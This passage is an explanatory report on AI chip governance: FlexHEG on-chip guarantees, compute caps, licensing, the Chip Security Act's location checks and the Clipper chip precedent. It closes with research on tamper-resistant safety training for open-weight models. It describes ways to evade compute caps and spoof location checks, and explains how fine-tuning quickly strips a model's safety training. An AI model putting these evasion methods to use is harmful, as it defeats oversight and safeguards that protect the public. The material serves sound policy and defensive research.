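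Whether the chip needs to destroy itself depends on its job. If it only supplies evidence about past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an inspector can find the damage and stop trusting that chip. If it has to enforce a rule in future, it needs to destroy itself when tampered with, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could open a merely tamper-evident enclosure, disable the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

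Sealing a chip makes it harder to cool and repair. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry out of the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware faults. Technicians could not open a FlexHEG enclosure to replace a part, so operators would need spare chips inside it. A larger enclosure around a whole server would be easier to design, but one successful break would expose several chips. A false alarm could also ruin hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars per chip.

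Petrie and Aarne's preferred shortcut is to build the guarantee processor into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. The card already handles traffic between servers and can read the AI chip's memory, and operators could replace it without waiting for a new generation of AI chips. However, this would sacrifice some security, because an attacker could disconnect a card more easily than circuits inside the chip.

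### A cap on training, step by step

Suppose that several states agree to ban any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of FlexHEG chips could keep count:

1. The states write the cap into the guarantee processor's firmware and sign it. Owners install the update.
2. Before a run, every chip restarts, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor takes a new identifier and sets its counter to zero.
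3. The guarantee processor counts the chip's operations, for instance by reading the performance counters already on the chip. It can also repeat a random sample of the calculations to check the results.
4. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with the number of operations each has performed.
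5. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own. It adds any chips that are new to it and keeps the higher number for those already listed.
6. When the numbers in the log add up to the cap, the guarantee processor blocks further training.

The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, chip A would add the total of 3,000 it received from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, its log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes the chips normally exchange.

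A developer could try to evade the cap by stopping just below it, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back as "training data" for a new run. To prevent this, an auditor could certify that people had produced the incoming data, or the chips could accept large amounts of data only after a delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer who kept restarting would need at least 30 months to reach ten times the cap. The count also leaves out computation whose results are discarded, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

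This rule avoids the main difficulty of Nvidia's mining limiter because the guarantee processor follows the data, without needing to infer what a program is for. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. They could also train several models below the cap and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest that regulators watch for many similar training runs at once.

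Rules that target harm more directly are harder to write. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG can't tell whether someone using a model to search a computer system for weaknesses wants to fix or exploit them.

### Who could change the rules

The designers want the rules to be updatable because the firmware will have bugs and because nobody knows which kinds of training will look dangerous in a few years. The chip would stop working unless its owner installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months, so owners could not ignore updates the way PC owners can with Secure Boot.

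Whoever controls the updates could also remove the rules or abuse them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore suggest dividing that power among a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The factory would store each approver's public key in the guarantee processor, which would accept a new rule only if every approver had signed it. If one government wanted a rule that slowed a rival's chips, the rival could refuse to sign.

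Unanimity makes the rules hard to abuse but also hard to tighten, because the approver least worried about a risk can block any response to it. The alternative is to require only some of the signatures, such as five out of seven. Any three states could then block a rule, but five could impose one on the other two. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

Because the rules expire, every chip would stop if the approvers could not agree on the next update in time. A single state could threaten this to win concessions, so Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules. But then a state might sign a stricter rule in public while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes that harder, but if there are only three approvers, two of them could still force concessions from the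 third.

A veto is most dangerous when the state holding it has found a way around the rules, because that state could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one free of the limits. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to key states. Repairs would probably be slow even if every state was honest. AMD took about 12 weeks to send out a fix for its flawed update check, without needing rival governments to examine and sign it first. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small changes, such as adjusting a number within an agreed range, but fixing a serious security flaw would usually require new code.

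To limit the power of the approvers, the designers also considered a permanent set of minimum rights. A chip whose rules had expired could still work in a small group of chips, or run models that the authorities had previously approved as safe. Because nobody could revoke these rights, nobody could make owners install a fix if the rights turned out to contain a loophole.

### Licences and limits on linking chips

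Two simpler designs would need much less agreement and much less new technology.

Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless its owner obtains a new licence. In the version from the American research institute RAND, which Ansari describes, an expired licence would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already used a similar method in a product called Intel On Demand to unlock features that customers pay for. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can deliver the licence by any means. Withholding a licence also works better than sending a command to stop, because the owner could block the command from reaching the chip.

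Licensing differs from a FlexHEG rule mainly in that the licensing authority can refuse a particular customer for any reason, while a rule applies equally to every chip. This is useful against smugglers, because an exporter can stop renewing the licences of missing chips. It also lets the issuing government shut down a foreign customer's data centre during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. FlexHEG could also use licences to force firmware updates, since each licence can specify the oldest version that the chip may run.

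The other design limits how many chips can work together. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In RAND's "fixed set" design, a chip would communicate at high speed only with a selected group of others. Ansari mentions a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to hold traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. FlexHEG could do the same by encrypting traffic and giving the keys only to approved chips.

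A limit on linking chips would not depend on identifying any particular kind of work, and it would not affect small users. However, developers are learning to train models over slow connections, which weakens the approach. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still small compared with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific work, and Ansari rates on-chip versions of the idea as speculative.

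### Can anyone prove that a chip will obey?

Dalrymple's original plan was more ambitious than the 2025 design. The chip would have bug-free software and tamper-proof hardware. It would enforce the agreed rules without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Restrictions on updates would prevent governments from taking this privacy away later. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a related ideal, provably compliant hardware, which would come with a mathematical proof that it met its specification.

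Proofs of this kind are realistic for some software. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) cites HACMS, a 2013–2017 project of the US military research agency DARPA, as evidence that programmers can write software without exploitable bugs. Dalrymple divides the question of whether FlexHEG as a whole is feasible into six smaller problems and says that not all of them are completely solved.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of the original plan were probably infeasible, at least for the first versions. A proof can only show that a device meets a precise specification, and nobody can yet specify precisely what makes an AI model safe. A ban on future backdoors would need a formal definition of a backdoor and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update, so that layer would have to be correct from the start.

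Aarne and Petrie write that physical defences are much less suited to formal verification than software or a chip's logical design. The proof behind PAL\*M, for example, does not cover physical attacks. A proof for FlexHEG's code would not show that the enclosure could keep out an attacker with a laboratory, but it would still be valuable because a software flaw can often be exploited on every chip at once.

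Without such a proof, the designers had to give up some of the privacy they wanted. Petrie and colleagues expect early FlexHEG chips to need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of each chip's owner and location.

### What it would take to break FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, although they can't estimate what it would cost per device. In April 2025, IBM and the company Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for hardware that stores cryptographic keys. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Engineers would also have to adapt these enclosures to the size and heat of an AI chip.

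The designers reply that FlexHEG only needs to make cheating cost more than it is worth. Whether it could do so depends on how many chips an attacker has to tamper with. A spy who wants a model's weights may have to open only one enclosure, and a state could spend a large sum on that. A state that wants to escape a training cap or a licence would have to modify thousands or even millions of chips. If every enclosure took days of skilled work to open, FlexHEG could prevent large-scale cheating even though a determined state could open any single one.

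That defence fails if an attacker finds a method that works on all the chips. A flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware might allow this, and Petrie and Aarne think a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to look for one. An attacker might also steal the keys that authorise updates. If updates need only one signature, a single theft could be enough to remove the rules from every chip that accepts the false update. If they need signatures from several governments, the thief would have to steal keys from each of them, which is a strong argument for sharing control even among allies who trust each other.

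A state that helps design or build the chips could plant a weakness in them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device lock itself if the processors disagree. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices and compare detailed images of the chips with the published design. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices (1 − 0.999^1000). For a batch of 100, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at preventing large-scale cheating than at protecting a secret that a single altered chip could reveal.

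### Chips outside the scheme

FlexHEG would not control the AI chips people already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to their leading designs, and that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the makers start. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished their largest planned data centres, but a built-in version can no longer meet that date.

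Aarne and Petrie would register the older data-centre chips and fit some of them with FlexHEG hardware. They would probably exempt gaming cards, because nobody could recall the ones already sold and a buyer who collected enough for a large cluster would attract attention. They argue more broadly that an agreement only has to cover the most powerful models. They expect the companies with the most computing power to stay ahead, and these companies could use their better models to defend against weaker ones.

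This is plausible for an agreement between states that fear each other's most advanced systems, but less reassuring for a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help make a biological weapon. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to produce such a model, and unregistered older chips may eventually be enough.

### Seals and inspectors

These difficulties strengthen Ansari's case for tamper evidence and a system of inspection modelled on nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' records of their nuclear material through site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A similar system for AI would use a register of chips. Inspectors could compare the register with the chips they found, measure a data centre's electricity use, and cut open some chips to look for changes.

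A seal is simpler than a self-destructing enclosure. It probably needs no battery, it can't destroy a chip by mistake, and technicians can fit it to existing servers. FlexHEG's designers also want to start with tamper evidence. Petrie and Aarne propose a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, whose first project is a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years. They disagree with Ansari more about how much protection to aim for later than about what to build first.

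Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only checks compliance would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. If a state catches its rival cheating, it can immediately drop its own limits unless its chips enforce them. In that case it must first find a way to disable the enforcement, while the rival pulls ahead. A constraint that is very hard to remove can therefore put the side that complies at a disadvantage. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage, but in 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible.

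Inspection also has weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, although doing this to a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing would be difficult. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might nuclear material. A government could also claim to have lost some chips and move them to a secret site. Inspectors would have little chance of finding them, but a licence would eventually expire wherever the chips were. Adding licences would therefore cover a gap left by Ansari's inspectors and tamper-evident seals.

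Other researchers want to avoid trusting the AI chip at all. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that operators could add to existing data centres, in principle using parts already on sale. Guards and inspectors would make sure that it was wired and installed correctly, but would not have to examine the inside of any chip. The version posted on the forum LessWrong is titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents another method that works outside the chip and gathers evidence of how a data centre uses its computing power. This method is not designed to find undeclared computers, so inspectors would still have to look for those.

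### Prototypes and tests

The parts of FlexHEG are at different stages of development. According to Petrie and Aarne, by April 2025 there was a prototype that monitored a chip by measuring its power use in detail. Open designs for secure processors, such as OpenTitan, could be a starting point for the guarantee processor. The enclosure is much further from use, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of FlexHEG to compromise on both security and the complexity of the rules they enforce.

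Chips on sale in 2026 do not fill the gap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers, requires tamper protection for AI chips and their memory. It notes that commercial chip makers still exclude physical attacks from what their products should withstand. It also advises AI companies to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being planned, because hardware security features take years to develop.

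Chip makers have little reason to do this work for a treaty that does not exist. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, therefore recommends a publicly funded research programme. It argues that the technology would also have commercial uses, such as protecting customers' models from theft and letting companies export chips more widely.

The most relevant test under way is an 18-month project described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, in which one side builds a verification system and the other tries to defeat it. The first design resembles the add-on version of FlexHEG. A separate control module starts before the server and checks the server's firmware, the trusted execution environments report which model is running, and a programmable network card restricts and monitors the traffic.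 Lucid cites a review that ranks this kind of hostile testing among the field's least developed areas.

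## The Chip Security Act and location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is much closer to taking effect than FlexHEG and would require far less. Exporters of advanced AI chips would need some way to confirm that nobody had diverted the chips to a banned destination such as China. Its supporters mostly favour a location check, in which a chip replies to a signal and the delay in the reply shows the farthest it can be from the sender. This would help the authorities notice that a smuggled chip was missing, but it would not stop the chip from working or slow it down.

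### From a bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a companion bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The sponsors wanted to stop smuggling that export controls had failed to prevent. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and smugglers can hide a diversion in any of those sales.

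The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were moving to add three export measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, a step Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure included in it is very likely to become law.

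Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. He agreed on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the wording from March could still change.

### What the bill would require

The March text defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The text lists a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site as one example. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require. If it chose audits, an exporter could comply by sending somebody to count the chips, without building anything into them. The Center for AI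 Safety, which supports the bill, presents audits as a way to cover data centres with no internet connection.

The bill would therefore not require anyone to embed a constraint, although it allows the Commerce Department to ask for one.

The department would have a year after the bill became law to require a basic mechanism, using techniques already feasible at enactment. The 2025 version allowed 180 days. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, and could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill passes in December 2026, the department might not require stronger mechanisms until about the end of 2030. By then, many of the chips on sale today would be of little use to smugglers.

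Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. They would have to include any evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. The bill thus relies on somebody noticing and reporting tampering, as Ansari's inspection scheme does.

Rehman, who has no legal background, sees a weakness in the word "periodic". If owners know when auditors are coming, they can hide evidence or bring chips back for the inspection. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by making some visits at random or with very little notice. The Commerce Department could require the same in its rules, but the March text does not oblige it to.

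### Measuring distance by delay

A location check uses trusted computers in known locations, called landmark servers. Each server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the signals travelled at most 300 × *t* kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

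Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a company in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. The realistic limit is nearer 400 kilometres, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The chip might be in Singapore or on Sumatra, but the exporter can rule out mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

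A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China. But a chip in Kuala Lumpur could be just as slow if the network was busy or sent the traffic by a roundabout route. A fast reply can clear a chip of suspicion because an owner can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply is only a reason to check again.

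Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not reach well inside data centres and are easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, concluded that checking by delay was the most promising method. An unsigned technical outline that builds on this work, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how to get closer estimates than the speed of light alone allows:

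1. Landmark servers first time messages to one another. They know the distances between them, so they can work out how far a signal usually gets in a given time on that part of the internet.
2. Several servers then contact the chip. Each takes about 20 measurements and keeps the fastest, which is the one least affected by congestion.
3. Each server converts its fastest time into a distance, and the system finds the area that fits all the distances.
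4. The system repeats the process over hours or days, and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The outline cites research in Europe in which 80 landmark servers located computers with a typical error of less than 100 kilometres. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China but less useful near a border, and the outline recommends extra servers around Taiwan and South Korea.

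These closer estimates are also easier to manipulate than the limit set by the speed of light, because they assume that the chip's connection is about as slow as others nearby. A chip on an unusually direct private line could appear closer than it is. The outline argues that such a line would be expensive and that other checks might expose it, which is probably true for a small smuggler, but a state that controls its own networks would find the deception easier.

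### What the check cannot show

The timing is only meaningful if the right chip is replying. Most AI chips cannot run the check alone, so the server's main processor handles the messages and the AI chip signs them with its secret key. If somebody copied that key to a computer in Malaysia, the computer could reply on behalf of a chip in China. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access might be able to extract the key.

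The researchers who forged attestations with keys from server processors did not get the key inside an Nvidia GPU. A smuggler would also have to repeat the physical attack on every chip. A flaw in the firmware that protects the keys would be more dangerous, because an attacker might be able to exploit it on every chip. Tee and Happel propose to recognise each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which should be harder to copy than a key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

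It is much easier for a smuggler to keep the chip from contacting the landmark servers at all. The chip then fails every check but still works normally. Honest owners also have chips that don't reply. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that some data centres have no outside connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Somebody would have to investigate each chip that doesn't reply, and might find that the buyer no longer exists. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers often import chips through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and send them on to China, after which the company disappears.

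Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a group of chips controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without moving them. Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would deal with that separately, so the weakness matters less if Congress passes the measures together.

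### CSET's study of viability and cost

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough assessment of location checks so far. It concludes that the checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost, and that they would help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it also finds serious shortcomings, which it says have received too little attention.

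The researchers compared five ways to check a chip's location: visits by inspectors, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and systems that locate the chip electronically. They assessed whether an outsider could verify each method's result, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether it could be repeated. Only visits and electronic checks based on signal delay met all four standards.

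They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of those two methods. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario, Tavenner reports. This strongly supports checking by delay first, if the model's assumptions about how smugglers respond are realistic. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on the leads, because a delay cannot show what has happened to a missing chip.

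CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS chooses one. It also recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation run the landmark servers. Otherwise a company could end up checking its own customers, and it would have an obvious reason not to check them carefully.

Earlier estimates suggest that cost is a minor obstacle. IAPS thought that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSIS expects a firmware update to cost less than $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only a few hundred advanced AI chips. Neither estimate appears to include the inspectors who would have to investigate the leads, and their work could easily cost more than the servers.

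### Whether chip makers can do it

The bill's supporters say the technology is ready. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that companies have used similar checks commercially for years. James Petrie, one of FlexHEG's designers, told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contain the key that a location check needs. If so, Nvidia could send out new firmware instead of redesigning the chip, which usually takes two to three years. Researchers have demonstrated a delay check on Nvidia's H100.

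The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full feasibility review first. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In November 2026, Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's position. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the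 story.

Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's conduct makes the account believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips in different data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software uses server data and signal delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains.

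Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can check the location of chips whose owners cooperate, but not that the check would withstand an owner who wanted to defeat it. Voltgrid News relays a warning that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the older H100s. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what will happen to companies that refuse.

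Much of the argument over feasibility is about different methods or different buyers. An audit is certainly feasible, and the bill would accept one. A delay check is also feasible if the buyer cooperates. Nobody has shown that a delay check can catch a state determined to evade it, but CSET's more modest case for delay checks does not depend on that ability.

### The H20 and the dispute over kill switches

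In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or let somebody disable them remotely, a feature known as a kill switch. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Days later an American official confirmed that Washington was exploring better location tracking for chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

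Nvidia's post *No Backdoors, No Kill Switches, No Spyware* argued in response that building such controls into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Transformer replied that a delay check doesn't need a backdoor or a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require either.

That is correct about the check itself, but Nvidia had some reason to worry about later requirements. According to CSIS, the 2025 bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, but directed the government to study whether chips should slow themselves down. The technical outline for location checks also suggests that, once the system had proved reliable, a chip could slow down or switch itself off after failed checks. Such a chip would be harder to smuggle, but a network fault or a mistaken reading could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

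Foreign buyers may also dislike a simple location check. CSIS compares the bill to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they fear American control through its software. Buyers who distrust American chips could turn to other suppliers, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, was still far behind in quality and scale.

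### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In its post, Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The Clinton administration announced this chip in April 1993 for use in telephones and other equipment. The chip encrypted calls strongly enough to keep out ordinary eavesdroppers, but the government kept a way to listen. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's secret key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both halves.

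The NSA designed the chip to resist tampering, so that nobody could study its secret encryption method or remove the government's access. Each call carried an extra block of data that police would need to recover the key for that call. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if this block was present and valid.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in that check. The chip recognised a valid block by a value only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possibilities. Blaze showed that a user could create a false block that other chips would accept, typically in less than an hour. The user would then have strong encryption, and police would get nothing useful from the block. The flaw was in the rules that the chip followed, so Blaze did not have to defeat the chip's tamper resistance.

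Few people wanted the chip even before Blaze's discovery. The scheme was voluntary, and buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere without giving the government a key. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed it. The US government was the only large customer for telephones with the chip, and by 1996 the scheme had effectively ended. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies used the episode to market their products as more private, at the expense of American firms.

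### How far the comparison holds

CSIS calls the parallels between the Clipper chip and the Chip Security Act "striking". That description fits one of them, which is that both schemes add something to an American product for the government's benefit that foreign customers have little reason to want. Clipper shows that those customers may buy something else, whether or not the technology works.

Clipper, though, would have given the government access to private conversations, whereas a delay check gives a chip's approximate location. The Center for AI Safety notes that the check would not reveal which models the chip was training or what data it was processing. Someone who stole Clipper's keys could have listened to people's calls, but stealing a chip's location key would mainly let a thief lie about where that chip was.

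In 1993, anyone who disliked Clipper could use other encryption, but a company that wants the fastest AI chips today has few alternatives to Nvidia. The Act would apply to every covered chip that leaves the United States, so a buyer could not avoid the check by choosing a different American chip. This lack of choice makes a quick collapse like Clipper's less likely, but it also gives other countries a stronger motive to develop their own chips.

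The flaw Blaze found in Clipper is the more useful warning for the engineers. Clipper's tamper resistance did not make up for a badly designed check, and it would not make up for a location check that accepted a reply from the wrong computer. A location check in firmware would at least be easier to correct than Clipper, whose design was fixed in the chip.

The comparison would be stronger under a stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Foreign buyers would have more reason to avoid a chip that depended on an American licence than one that only reported its approximate location.

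## Training language models to resist tampering

Any limit on what an open-weight model tells its user has to be in the weights. Licences and location checks on chips do not restrict the model's answers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) point out that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release. Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

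Several research teams have tried to make safety training harder to undo. The first prominent attempt, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), withstood most of its designers' attacks, but other researchers broke it by rerunning some of the same attacks. In August 2026, a study of 21 open-weight models found effective ways to tamper with every one.

### Why safety training comes off so easily

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Safety training comes later and is much shorter. It teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who wants the model to answer a chemistry question it has been trained to decline, for example, only has to change when it answers, without teaching it any chemistry.

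Attackers can undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. In each step of fine-tuning, the training software runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone ordinary safety training within dozens of steps. The same is true of "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget a subject. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

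Weights have no signature check like the one that protects firmware, so anyone with a copy can change them unless a manufacturer has wired them into a chip.

### How TAR trains against tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first described TAR in a preprint. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) then published a revised version under the same title at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their idea was to attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust its weights so that later attacks would fail. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they proceeded as follows:

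1. They gave the model an initial safeguard, which did not need to resist tampering. It made the model's internal response to texts on the dangerous subject resemble random noise.
2. They simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, and measured at intervals how well the attack was working.
3. They returned to the weights from before the attack and adjusted them so that the attack would have worked less well. The same adjustment also had to preserve the model's ordinary skills.
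4. They repeated the second and third steps 750 times.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affected the result of a 64-step attack would have taken too much computation, so the researchers treated the attack as a fixed change added to the weights. They worked out which adjustment would have helped the attacked model and made the same adjustment to the original model.

The training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

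```
λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ]  +  λ_retain · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

where  L_retain( θ; D_retain ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]
```

An L stands for a loss, a number that training tries to reduce.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, which the training adjusts |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them |
| E | An average, over the simulated attacks in the first line and over ordinary texts in the second |
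| D_TR | Texts on the dangerous subject |
| L_TR | The tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the simulated attack has failed |
| D_retain | Ordinary texts, each called x |
| L_retain | The retain loss, which is low when the model's ordinary skills have survived |
| L_LM(θ, x) | The model's error when it predicts the words of text x |
| h_θ(x) | The numbers that the model computes internally as it reads x |
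| h_θ₀(x) | The same numbers before the tamper-resistance training began |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | The importance of each goal (4 and 1 for biosecurity) |

The expression between the double bars measures how much the model's internal response to an ordinary text has changed. If the training damages the model's ordinary skills, the second half of the sum grows, which discourages such damage.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. An earlier method, by Henderson and colleagues, tried to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa's team tried this, the model produced huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then recovered. The team instead used entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is and is highest when the model considers every possible next word equally likely. L_TR is negative entropy, so it is lowest when the attacked model can still only guess. With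 this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at all 64 steps.

### What the designers found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They tested it on multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but do not ask directly for hazardous information. Guessing gets 25% right. The researchers then attacked each protected model in 24 or 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning.

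| Subject | Correct answers without a safeguard | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
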